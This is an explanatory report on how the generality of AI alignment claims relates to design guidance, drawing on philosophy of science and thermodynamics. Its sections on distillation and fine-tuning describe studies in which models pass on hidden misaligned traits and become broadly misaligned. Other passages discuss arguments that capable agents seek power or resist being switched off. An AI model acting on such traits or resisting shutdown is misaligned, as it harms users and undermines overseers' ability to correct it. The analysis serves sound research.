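# The Tradeoff Between the Generality of Alignment Claims and Their Guidance for Design

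## The claim that general statements about AI give little design guidance

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in ways that people want. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (2025) describes it as guiding AI systems toward behaviour that fits society's expectations. By this definition, a system can reach its intended goal and still be misaligned if it does unacceptable things on the way. An alignment claim is a statement about which systems will behave well or badly, or about what makes them do so. Some alignment claims concern a single model or training method, while a *general claim* is meant to hold for every member of a very wide class of systems, such as all agents or all learners.

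Researchers have reason to want general claims because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in its technical research agenda that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems is hard or impossible to begin without working designs for them. It therefore looked for problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. This approach became known as agent foundations, and it seeks a mathematical theory of agents in general, with few assumptions about how engineers build them.

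Engineers have to choose a starting model, a dataset, and a way of scoring answers. The *design space* is the set of systems that an engineer could choose to build, or believes someone could build, and the *design content* of a claim is how far it narrows the engineer's choice within that space. Critics of general claims say that such claims have very little design content.

In the LessWrong discussion *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant was sceptical of any "for all" claim about minds and wanted evidence about the kind of superintelligence that people are actually heading towards. Another answered that an AI might invent new kinds of AI, so the systems people build now may not resemble the ones that eventually matter. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes both points in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He distrusts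 predictions about AI from first principles, but he allows that powerful AI might have a different architecture from today's language models, and that within one or two years the current generation of AI might build the next one autonomously.

### Agents and neural networks

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Under broad definitions, even a thermostat is an agent. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and a higher total counts as better performance. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, whether or not the agent observes it. An expected utility maximizer picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. If its utility is the number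 of paperclips in existence, it will prefer a 50% chance of ten new paperclips (an expected value of five) to a guaranteed four.

These definitions don't specify what is inside the agent. It could be a neural network, which is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Developers usually set the parameters by *gradient descent*, in which a training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The network's structure is called its *architecture*. Most large language models, which produce text, use an architecture called the transformer. Developers often *fine-tune* such a model, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset.

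### Two claims and one design choice

The orthogonality thesis is a general claim stated in terms of agents and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent of almost any ability "could in principle" have almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A very capable system could therefore aim only to count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal.

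The argument for the thesis doesn't depend on how the agent works. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website of technical explanations, asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out which policies produce many paperclips. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same factual questions, and they would be no harder without the payment. The weak form of the thesis concludes that such an agent exists somewhere in the design space. The strong form adds that the agent need not be convoluted or inefficient, so pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

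Both forms claim only that some agent exists, and Arbital explicitly notes that neither describes every agent. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world. The researcher Jessica Taylor also finds the words "could in principle" loose, since every combination of intelligence and goal might exist mathematically while some are far more natural and likely than others. Bostrom also notes in the 2012 paper that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal.

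The contrasting claim is about trained neural networks. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. They instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a plain number sequence, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

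Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a model with broadly harmful tendencies, its student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. When they repeated the test with the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only correct and innocuous ones, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for controls.

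The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same starting model, or from starting models that behave alike, and it mostly failed otherwise. The only differently named models that influenced each other, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, reportedly share a starting point. Putting the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it had no effect. Even within a model family, preferences for certain animals did not transfer with some open models, and Cloud and colleagues do not know why.

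They also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent that lowers some error measure *L*. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to what the teacher learned. The student's change in parameters cannot point against the teacher's (their inner product is never negative), so the student's step also lowers *L* unless the two changes are exactly perpendicular.

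A developer might want to train a new model on mathematics solutions written by an older model that the developer suspects has bad tendencies. The new model could start from the same base as the older one or from an unrelated base. The experiments give a reason to choose the unrelated base, because filtering the solutions may not remove the tendencies when the bases match. They also give a reason to record where models and data come from, which Cloud and colleagues recommend for safety evaluations. The orthogonality thesis doesn't help the developer choose a base, because it is equally true for both.

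### The argument in steps

Critics generalize from cases like this one. Their argument runs:

1. Possible AI systems differ greatly from one another.
2. A claim that is true of all of them can mention only what they all share.
3. What all the options share cannot decide between the options.
4. So an engineer who wants guidance needs further premises, which hold for some options and fail for others.

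Arbital supports the starting premise by counting possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so "no mind has property P" has that many chances to be false, and "some mind has property P" has as many chances to be true. Arbital acknowledges that this argument is extremely generic and would work for any property. The count also shows only how many possible counterexamples there are, and a claim with a valid proof holds regardless of that number. The relevant space may be even larger, since Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, treats mind-like systems as only one part of the space of possible intelligent systems.

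The *scope* of a claim is the class of systems it is about. As scope widens, the systems in the class generally have less in common, though the formal relation between scope and precision is more complicated than this. If the class includes transformers, hand-written search programs and machines nobody has thought of, a claim about every member cannot rely on parameters or gradient descent.

Step 3 is about choosing between designs. An engineer who knows only that every bridge must carry its own weight cannot yet choose between steel and stone. That fact is important, and it becomes useful once the engineer also knows how strong and how heavy each material is. Those figures differ between the options, so they are further premises of the kind that step 4 requires. Existence claims such as orthogonality have a similar limit for a different reason. An engineer who knows that a paperclip maximizer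 is a possible design still does not know whether the model now in training is becoming one.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum essay that argues the critics' case, proposes the further premise that future systems will be neural networks. This is an *architecture-specific premise*, an assumption true only of systems with a certain structure or training method. The essay argues that if gradient descent produces the system, a solution to alignment must be a training setup, with choices about architecture, data and reward. The premise also reveals a new problem, called inner misalignment, in which a trained network may end up with a different goal from the one its developers tried to instil. According to the essay, this problem arises from a particular way of building AI, so a general theory of agents would help little with it.

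Sometimes a general argument appears to reach a strong conclusion, but critics suspect that it relies on unstated premises. Amodei makes this criticism of a well-known argument that a model trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will then seek power in the real world. He objects that the argument "masks many hidden assumptions", above all that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal. He writes that Anthropic's own research instead finds that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these.

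Further premises, however, can be wrong or hold under narrower conditions than assumed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The same code did not produce this effect when the user in the training data openly requested insecure code, for instance for teaching. A developer could conclude that honest framing makes such data safe.

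*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) soon contradicted that lesson. It retested the effect of training on openly requested code and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. A related claim, that a little good data quickly repairs a model damaged in this way, has also weakened. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found such a rapid repair in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, but the effect largely disappeared when the good answers were made as short as the bad ones. This evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of data, so it may not carry over to others. There is a strategic dispute about how much alignment research should risk findings that don't hold up in exchange for more usable results.

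### Yudkowsky's 2017 note

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a leading advocate of general theory, had already granted much of the critics' starting point. In *Theory of (advanced) agents*, a short reference note last updated in February 2017, he wrote that many questions in alignment depend on what one can say about the whole design space of powerful agents, but that "only very weak statements seem likely to be true about the whole design space". He gave the orthogonality thesis as an example of a claim about that space.

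Yudkowsky then falls back on *conditional claims*, which have the form "If a system has feature F, then it has property B". Bostrom's paper contains a typical one. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, then under fairly wide conditions the agent has a reason to keep itself in existence, because it can do more for the goal if it is still around. The claim does not assume that all agents have such goals. To use it, though, an engineer has to find out whether the planned system will have one, and that depends on the system's structure and training. The theorem about teachers and students is also conditional, and its conditions are things a developer can check, such as a shared starting point.

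According to the note, general theory can also refute people who say that Y will happen with no need for X. Arbital calls such views inevitablist. One of them holds that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. This is a strong claim about every mind, so the weak claim that at least one possible agent would keep making paperclips is enough to refute it.

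The note is only a few sentences long and is hedged with the word "seem", so it is weak evidence for the premise. It is better evidence of where the two sides disagree. Yudkowsky accepts that the design space is very wide and that little holds across all of it, but still thinks general theory is worth doing. Some defenders reply that a general claim can rule out whole classes of designs at once, including designs nobody has yet proposed. Others reply that researchers can use general claims to decide which problems and system features to study before anyone has a finished design to judge.

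## How scope, precision and design guidance are related

The critics infer that a claim with wide scope has weak content, and that a claim with weak content gives no guidance. Both inferences can fail. One claim can cover more systems than another and also have more content. A claim can also describe every system in its scope very exactly and still give an engineer no reason to prefer one of them. A claim's scope, its *precision* (how narrowly it describes the systems in its scope) and its design content therefore need separate treatment.

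### Why a wider claim can have more content

The philosopher Karl Popper used examples from astronomy to work out how scope and precision are related. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he argues that a statement has more content the more it rules out. Statement A has more content than statement B if every observation that would refute B would also refute A, and some further observations would refute only A.

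The statement "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" has wider scope than "all orbits of planets are circles", and it also has more content. The statement about planets can be derived from it, but not the reverse. A planet on a non-circular path would refute both statements, while a moon or a comet on such a path would refute only the one about heavenly bodies.

Greater precision also adds content. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so "all orbits of planets are circles" rules out more than "all orbits of planets are ellipses". Popper writes such laws in the form "for every x, if x is A, then x is B". A law has wider scope when more things meet condition A, and greater precision when fewer things meet condition B. Either change adds content if the other part of the law stays fixed. If scope widens while precision falls, we may not be able to rank the two laws by content. For example,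 "all orbits of planets are circles" and "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses" can't be ranked this way, because neither follows from the other.

Widening a law makes it less precise only because the law must stay true. Astronomers measure how far an orbit departs from a circle by its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. Every planet in the solar system has an orbital eccentricity below 0.21, while Halley's comet has one of about 0.97. A single law for planets and comets must therefore replace "below 0.21" with something like "below 1", which is true of every ellipse. The wider law is less precise about planets, but if comets moved as planets do, the original limit would hold for both.

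The same point holds for any general claim. Let *S* be the scope of a claim and *T* the set of all possible systems that have property *P*. The claim "every system in *S* has *P*" is true exactly when *S* lies inside *T*. Making *P* more precise shrinks *T*, and widening the scope enlarges *S*, so each change makes it harder for *S* to fit. If *S* contains every possible system, *T* must too for the claim to be true.

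In the distillation experiments of Cloud and colleagues, a student model usually picked up its teacher's traits from filtered data when both came from the same starting model. This does not hold for every pair of models. A claim that did would have to be about as weak as "a student may or may not pick up its teacher's traits". No observation could refute that sentence, and Popper assigns such statements zero content.

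The second step of the critics' argument therefore needs a correction, because a claim can have wide scope and still be informative. If someone proved that every agent with a certain feature resists being switched off, an engineer who works only with transformers could apply the result to transformers. The result wouldn't be less useful to that engineer because it also covers other machines. General claims become weaker when the systems they cover vary widely and the claims must hold for even the oddest of them.

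Popper also assigns zero empirical content to purely existential statements, since no number of failed searches can refute them. The weak orthogonality thesis is such a statement, so by his standard it has no empirical content. It still has logical content, which is how it can refute the inevitablist view.

### Levins on generality, realism and precision

Population biologists have argued for decades over a similar problem in building models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how to model many species that evolve and interact in a changing environment. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Good computers of the time could not solve the equations, and a solution would have meant nothing to readers.

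Biologists therefore have to simplify. Levins argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision together, and he described three ways of giving something up:

- Many fishery biologists sacrifice generality. They measure the few quantities that matter for one population over a short period, and they get exact, testable predictions about that population.
- Physicists who move into biology tend to sacrifice realism. They write general equations with exact solutions, but leave out such things as time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth.
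- Levins himself preferred to sacrifice precision. His models assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and they yield predictions of the form "more here than there", for example when comparing tropical with temperate species.

Levins also explained why general models are imprecise. They leave out small or rare effects, don't specify the exact form of their equations, and merge many causes into one summary quantity. One of his examples of such a quantity is the uncertainty of an environment. Changes over time, patchiness and low productivity all increase it, and species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broader range of conditions. A biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't work out the cause without what Levins called subordinate models, which connect the summary quantity to particular features of the species and its surroundings. He concluded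 that general models are "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding nature. The critics of general alignment theory would accept the "not sufficient" part, since they are asking for subordinate models when they ask for further premises.

A result can also look general but depend on one simplification. Levins's example starts from the equation d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *x* is the size of a population, *r* is how fast it can grow, and *K* is the number the environment can support. Biologists had derived from this equation that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average, because a high *r* also makes the population crash faster whenever it is above *K*. Adding a term for outside predators, which remove a fraction *p* of the population per unit of time, reverses this conclusion. With a constant *K*, the population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which is larger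 when *r* is larger. If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, a species with *r* = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with *r* = 0.5 settles at 800.

Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that make different simplifications, and to trust the results they all produce. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The remedy suits alignment theory, which uses simplified models of agents. It partly addresses Amodei's complaint about hidden assumptions, because a result that still holds when an assumption changes doesn't depend on that assumption. But comparing the models can't show whether a result depends on an assumption they all share.

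### Whether the tradeoff is necessary

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober rejected the idea that generality, realism and precision must conflict. Their 1993 paper, *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, defined these terms, which Levins had left undefined. According to Plutynski's *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006), they consider a model more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it accounts for more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it predicts exact values.

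Orzack and Sober's counterexample uses one model that contains another as a special case. The equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN* describes a population *N* whose growth is unaffected by crowding. The equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *cN*² includes crowding, and it reduces to the first equation when *c* is zero. The larger model applies wherever the smaller one does and accounts for one more variable, so a modeller who moves to it gains realism without losing generality. Orzack and Sober argued that adding a variable need not reduce precision either.

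Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied this. He had claimed that nobody can *maximize* all the aims together. It would be absurd to claim that they can never increase together, he argued, since one could always make a model worse in every respect and then reverse the changes. He plotted the available models on a graph, with generality on one axis and realism on the other. A modeller who starts with a poor model near the origin can improve both. Near the outer edge of the available models the joint improvements get smaller, and at the edge any gain in one brings a loss in the other. Levins also asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to an equation if new terms always advanced all three aims.

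The reply is convincing as a defence of the 1966 paper, but it doesn't explain what creates the edge. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end*, takes the original argument to be that a model that maximized all three aims would be too unwieldy to use. Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, likewise traces the tradeoff to the complexity of living systems and the limits of the people who study them. Plutynski calls it a pragmatic claim rather than a logical one. Better computers or mathematical tools can move a limit of this kind by making larger models manageable. The limit also gives no reason to think that a particular general claim about AI is already at the edge. The claim may just be badly stated, and a better version could be both wider and more precise.

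Levins also pointed out that a mathematical generalization holds for every member of a class, while a scientific one may hold for most tropical forests or most beetles. Replacing "every" with "most" lets a claim stay precise without being refuted by unusual cases. But this requires some way of counting the cases, as biologists can do by sampling beetles. Nobody can sample future AI systems, so a claim about "most" of them depends on how its author chooses to weight the possibilities.

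### Possible targets and actual targets

The philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg later made the dispute more exact by asking what kind of tradeoff was at issue. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguish three:

- In a *strict tradeoff*, raising one quality necessarily lowers the other.
- In an *increase tradeoff*, nobody can raise both qualities at the same time.
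- In a *Levins tradeoff*, nobody can bring both qualities to their maximum at the same time.

The model that includes crowding shows that a modeller can sometimes improve two qualities together, so it counts against a strict tradeoff or an increase tradeoff between them, but not against a Levins tradeoff.

They then examined precision and generality. Precision here means how narrowly a modeller specifies the values of a model's parameters. Generality can mean the number of *actual* systems the model fits or the number of *possible* systems it fits, and the two meanings give different results.

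For possible systems the tradeoff is strict, and the proof uses only subsets. Take a model of population growth and specify that the growth rate lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Then narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.3:

1. Every growth rate in the narrow range is also in the wide range.
2. So every possible population that fits the narrow specification also fits the wide one.
3. A population with a growth rate of 0.4 is possible, and it fits only the wide specification.
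4. So the possible populations that fit the narrow specification are a proper subset of those that fit the wide one.

Every gain in precision therefore rules out some possible populations. The ranges have to be compared by subset because both contain infinitely many values, so counting those values would not distinguish them. The proof applies only to specifications where one range contains the other. It doesn't cover ranges that overlap only partly, such as 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5.

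Matthewson and Weisberg's result is compatible with Popper's because they count only the systems that a description fits, whereas Popper compares statements whether or not they are true. For Popper, a false law about all orbits can have very high content. Matthewson and Weisberg's proof concerns the set *T* of systems that have a property, and *T* shrinks as the property becomes more precise.

Narrowing a range of values never brings more systems within it, but how many actual systems it excludes depends on how alike they are. Populations of cane toads grow at different rates, so a narrower range of growth rates soon excludes some real populations. Electrons all have the same mass, about 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, so a physicist can repeatedly narrow the range around that value without excluding any.

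The strict tradeoff therefore applies to claims about every possible mind, but not to claims about every powerful AI system that people will actually build. If those systems all turn out to be neural networks trained by gradient descent, a fairly precise claim could hold for all of them. It could not if they vary at least as much as toad populations do. Part of the dispute over general claims is thus about how uniform future AI systems will be.

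The comparison with electrons is limited because engineers will decide what future AI systems are like, partly based on claims about them. An engineer comparing two designs needs to know how each would behave, including the one that nobody builds. The class of systems that matters for design is therefore larger than the class that will exist, though far smaller than the class of all possible minds.

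### Measuring design content

Electrons also show that a claim can be precise without guiding design. Physicists know the mass of an electron very precisely, but an engineer can't use it to choose between electrons because they all have the same mass. A vague claim can be more useful. "Bridges of this shape fall down in high winds" doesn't specify the wind speed or how long the bridge lasts, but an engineer can use it to rule out that shape.

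A simple number makes the comparison easier. Define the design content of a claim, in bits, as

log₂(options before the claim / options left after it).

A claim that halves the list of design options gives 1 bit of guidance, and one that cuts it to a quarter gives 2 bits. This measure is an illustration made up for this report and is not established in the literature on tradeoffs.

Suppose an engineer is choosing among 16 designs. Each design either has or lacks each of four features, F, G, H and T, where T means that the system is a transformer. Eight designs are transformers. Four of the 16 have both F and G.

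| Claim | Options before | Options left | Design content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement true of all 16 designs | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |
| Any design with F and G fails | 16 | 12 | 0.42 bits |
| Only one of the transformers works, for an engineer who has already chosen transformers | 8 | 1 | 3 bits |
| Only one of the transformers works, for an engineer who is still open to all designs | 16 | 9 | 0.83 bits |

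The claim about transformers gives 3 bits to an engineer who has settled on transformers. For an engineer who hasn't, it rules out seven designs and leaves nine: the one good transformer and the eight non-transformers, which the claim doesn't cover. If that engineer then decides against transformers, the claim gives no bits. The claim about F and G gives 0.42 bits in all three situations, because it rules out two of the eight transformers and two of the eight other designs.

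An engineer who doesn't yet know which architecture will matter can compare how much information the two claims give on average. The claim about transformers gives 3 bits if the system is a transformer and none otherwise, so its average is above 0.42 bits whenever the chance of a transformer is above about 14%. The example is invented, but it shows why someone quite uncertain about the future might still prefer to study one architecture.

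Narrow claims don't always give more guidance than general ones. "Any design that lacks F, G or H fails" applies to all 16 designs and rules out all but two, one transformer and one other machine. It gives 3 bits of information to an engineer who hasn't chosen an architecture. Generality alone doesn't show that true claims this strong are rare in alignment, so the critics need a separate argument that they are.

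The measure also depends on how the engineer lists the designs. Suppose the engineer lists ten slightly different versions of each of the four designs with F and G, and lists every other design once. The claim about F and G then rules out 40 of 52 entries, and its design content rises from 0.42 to 2.1 bits, although the machines haven't changed. Popper warned of a similar problem with his own concept, and held that any numerical measure of content includes an arbitrary element.

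A claim has practical value only if it changes a choice, so a high number of bits doesn't guarantee practical value. If the engineer was never going to build a design with F and G, the 0.42 bits have no practical value. A claim that removes one design out of 16 gives only 0.09 bits, but it could prevent a disaster if the engineer was about to build that design. The calculation also treats every claim as true. For example, the apparent lesson that honest framing makes insecure code safe as training data would have scored well until later tests contradicted it.

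### Conditional claims and the limit on heat engines

The claim "any design with F and G fails" is true of all 16 designs in the example, but it rules out only those that have both features. It has no consequences for the rest. The third step of the critics' argument, which holds that what all the options share cannot decide between them, overlooks this case. The link between the features and failure holds for every design, but it can still decide between them because only some have both features.

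One example comes from the theory of heat engines. In 1824, when steam engines already drained mines and drove ships, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He complained that attempts to improve the engines were "directed almost by chance". Engineers didn't know whether improvement had a limit, or whether air or some other vapour would work better than steam. Carnot wanted principles that would apply to "all imaginable heat-engines", whatever substance they used and however they used it.

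He argued that a steam engine produces motion as heat passes from the furnace through the steam to the cold water of the condenser, without using up the heat. The engine could not run without something colder than the furnace. In an ideal case the process could also run backwards, so that supplying motion would carry the heat from the cold body back to the hot one.

Carnot then supposed that some other engine produced more motion from the same heat and two temperatures. Its owner could use part of that motion to run the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the furnace, and keep the rest of the motion. Repeating this would produce endless motion from nothing. Since that is impossible, no engine can do better than the ideal reversible one, whatever substance it uses. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that an engine moves without consuming. Physicists later abandoned that idea and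 repaired the argument, but they kept the limit.

In its modern form, the limit concerns the share of the heat drawn from the hot source that an engine can turn into work. That share is at most

1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h is the temperature of the hot source and *T*c that of the cold one, both in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With a cold side at 300 K and a hot side at 600 K, the limit is 50%. With the hot side at 900 K it is 67%. The formula holds for every engine that works between two such temperatures, and a builder can draw a lesson from it. The cold side is often the surrounding air or a river, which the builder cannot make much colder, so the way to raise the limit is to make the hot side hotter. A search for a miraculous vapour will not raise it at all.

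The formula is both general and precise because it assigns each engine an efficiency ceiling that depends on two of that engine's own properties. The same exact rule therefore applies to very different machines and still ranks them by their ceilings.

The builder also needs to know things that don't follow from Carnot's limit: which metals can survive at 900 K, how to reduce friction, and how far below the limit a real engine will fall. These depend on the particular machine, as the critics would expect.

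In *Putting Science to Work*, the philosopher David Miller (2007) puts the case against theory more strongly, arguing that the influence of theoretical science on technology is "almost entirely negative". A typical law has the form "if A happens, then C follows". An engineer usually starts with the desired result C and needs to find an A that produces it. Deduction offers no practical way to find one, so somebody has to guess. For example, physicists knew that atoms held a vast store of energy, but atomic theory did not show them how to release it. Miller allows an exception when the engineer already knows how to bring about A.

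Miller's argument counts against the idea that a general theory of agents will provide a finished design. It still allows theory to rule out bad designs, which is most of what the defenders claim for it. Carnot's limit falls somewhere between ruling out bad designs and providing a finished one. A builder can make the furnace hotter, but this raises only the maximum possible efficiency, and the builder must still invent an engine that comes near it.

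Another weakness of conditional warnings is that "any design with F fails" does not imply that a design without F works. Bostrom's claim about self-preservation has a similar limit, because a system without long-term goals would lack one reason for self-preservation but might resist being switched off for some other reason. In the example with 16 designs, the claim does not rule out the remaining 12, but it does not show that any of them works either.

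Some conditions are also much harder to check than others. A builder can measure a furnace's temperature with a thermometer, but no comparable instrument shows how far into the future a neural network's goals extend, or whether it has goals in the relevant sense. A conditional claim about agents can therefore be proved years before anyone finds a way to check whether its condition holds.

### Excluding designs that people wrongly believe possible

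Even a claim that holds unconditionally for every possible system can guide design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "all As are X" is equivalent to "no A is not-X", and that one can therefore state the law of conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Robert Crease's *No-way physics* (2007) places the first two laws of thermodynamics in a small group of principles that amount to "that cannot happen".

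Such a law removes nothing from the list of machines that are possible, so its design content relative to that list is zero. But engineers choose from the machines they *believe* possible, and that list can include impossible ones. If an inventor is considering 20 machines and four of them would need perpetual motion, the law reduces the list to 16 and gives 0.32 bits. It also saves the years the inventor might have worked on those four. The inventor doesn't have to examine their gears and magnets, because the law covers every arrangement of parts, including those nobody has drawn yet.

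Some general results about learning and alignment may have this kind of use. The no-free-lunch theorem, for instance, counts against finding a learning method that beats every other method on every possible problem. Impossibility theorems in alignment show that no system of a certain kind can meet a certain set of requirements together. How much such a theorem helps depends on what people believed before they read it. A proof that nobody can build a certain safe system helps a great deal if a laboratory's safety plan relied on building one, but little if nobody was trying to.

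## Two claims about agents in general: utility maximization and power-seeking

Some arguments about AI risk rely on the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will act as an expected utility maximizer, whatever its architecture or goals. The power-seeking theorems are almost as general. They connect many different goals to staying switched on and keeping options open. In both cases the most general version gives an engineer very little to act on, and researchers have made it more informative by adding premises about what agents value or how people train them.

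### The argument from coherence

The usual argument for utility maximization starts with an agent whose preferences are circular. It prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and it will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. If it holds tea, a trader can sell it juice, then coffee, then tea again. The agent ends with the drink it started with and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have left it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none.

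John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. An agent's preferences match the maximization of some expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
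- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third gamble.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Coherence arguments combine these two ideas. A highly capable agent would notice that traders could exploit its preferences and would correct them until they satisfied the axioms, so it would act as an expected utility maximizer. Many people add that such agents are dangerous, because maximizing a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe.

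### Shah's twitching robot

Shah (2018) objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every possible policy maximizes some utility function, including the policy of a robot that only twitches.

Suppose the robot can twitch its left or right arm at each of three steps, and a random number generator has set the order as left, right, right. A utility function can give one point for each step at which the robot's action matches this order. In symbols, *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise, where *h* is everything that has happened so far. The robot's sequence earns 3 points and each of the other seven possible sequences earns at most 2, so the robot perfectly maximizes this function.

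The construction needs a small change if an action can end the robot's life. If the third twitch would break the robot, it could skip that twitch, lose one point, and collect more points afterwards. Changing the function to award no points from the first departure onwards fixes this, because no departure can then increase the robot's total.

Anyone can write a utility function that a thermostat or a rock maximizes, and one can be written for any other imaginable behaviour. The claim "this agent maximizes some expected utility" is therefore true of every design, so it gives an engineer no information for choosing among them. Even the law against perpetual motion offers more guidance, because it rules out some machines.

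The theorem is still useful. As Shah explains, it describes how an agent should choose under uncertainty if it already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. Most of its axioms concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require only that the ranking be transitive. If an "outcome" is a whole history of the universe, an observer can always meet that requirement by ranking the history that happened above the others.

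Shah concludes that the familiar dangers come from *goal-directed* behaviour, which the essay treats as an intuitive category. The twitching robot is not goal-directed, and neither is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Not every wrong utility function is dangerous, either. For example, if a function over histories mistakenly assigns maximum utility to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the only resulting harm is a sore toe.

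A twitching robot could still be intelligent, in that it could in principle predict the world very accurately without using its predictions when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But that is a fact about the people who build AI, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without relying on such facts.

### Why coherence might still push towards goals

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this logic but asks when it is useful to model a system as a maximizer. A chess program is usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. But for the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts just as well as one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility, and it is far shorter. Fernandez proposes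 that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer. The choice of programming language affects the comparison of program lengths only by a fixed amount.

This definition does separate chess programs from twitching robots. In a comment on Fernandez's post, Shah objected that many people's best model of a laptop is that it has goals, which is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. This objection works against a test based on the model a particular observer finds easiest, but less well against one based on the shortest program. Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for design. An engineer must work out how a proposed architecture would behave before applying the test, and could then check directly whether it deceives people. The test can therefore classify a system whose behaviour is known, but it gives little help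 in choosing what to build.

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any impossible. Grace also separates an agent's behaviour from the preferences that produce it. An assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes.

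An outsider could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful systems may outcompete it.

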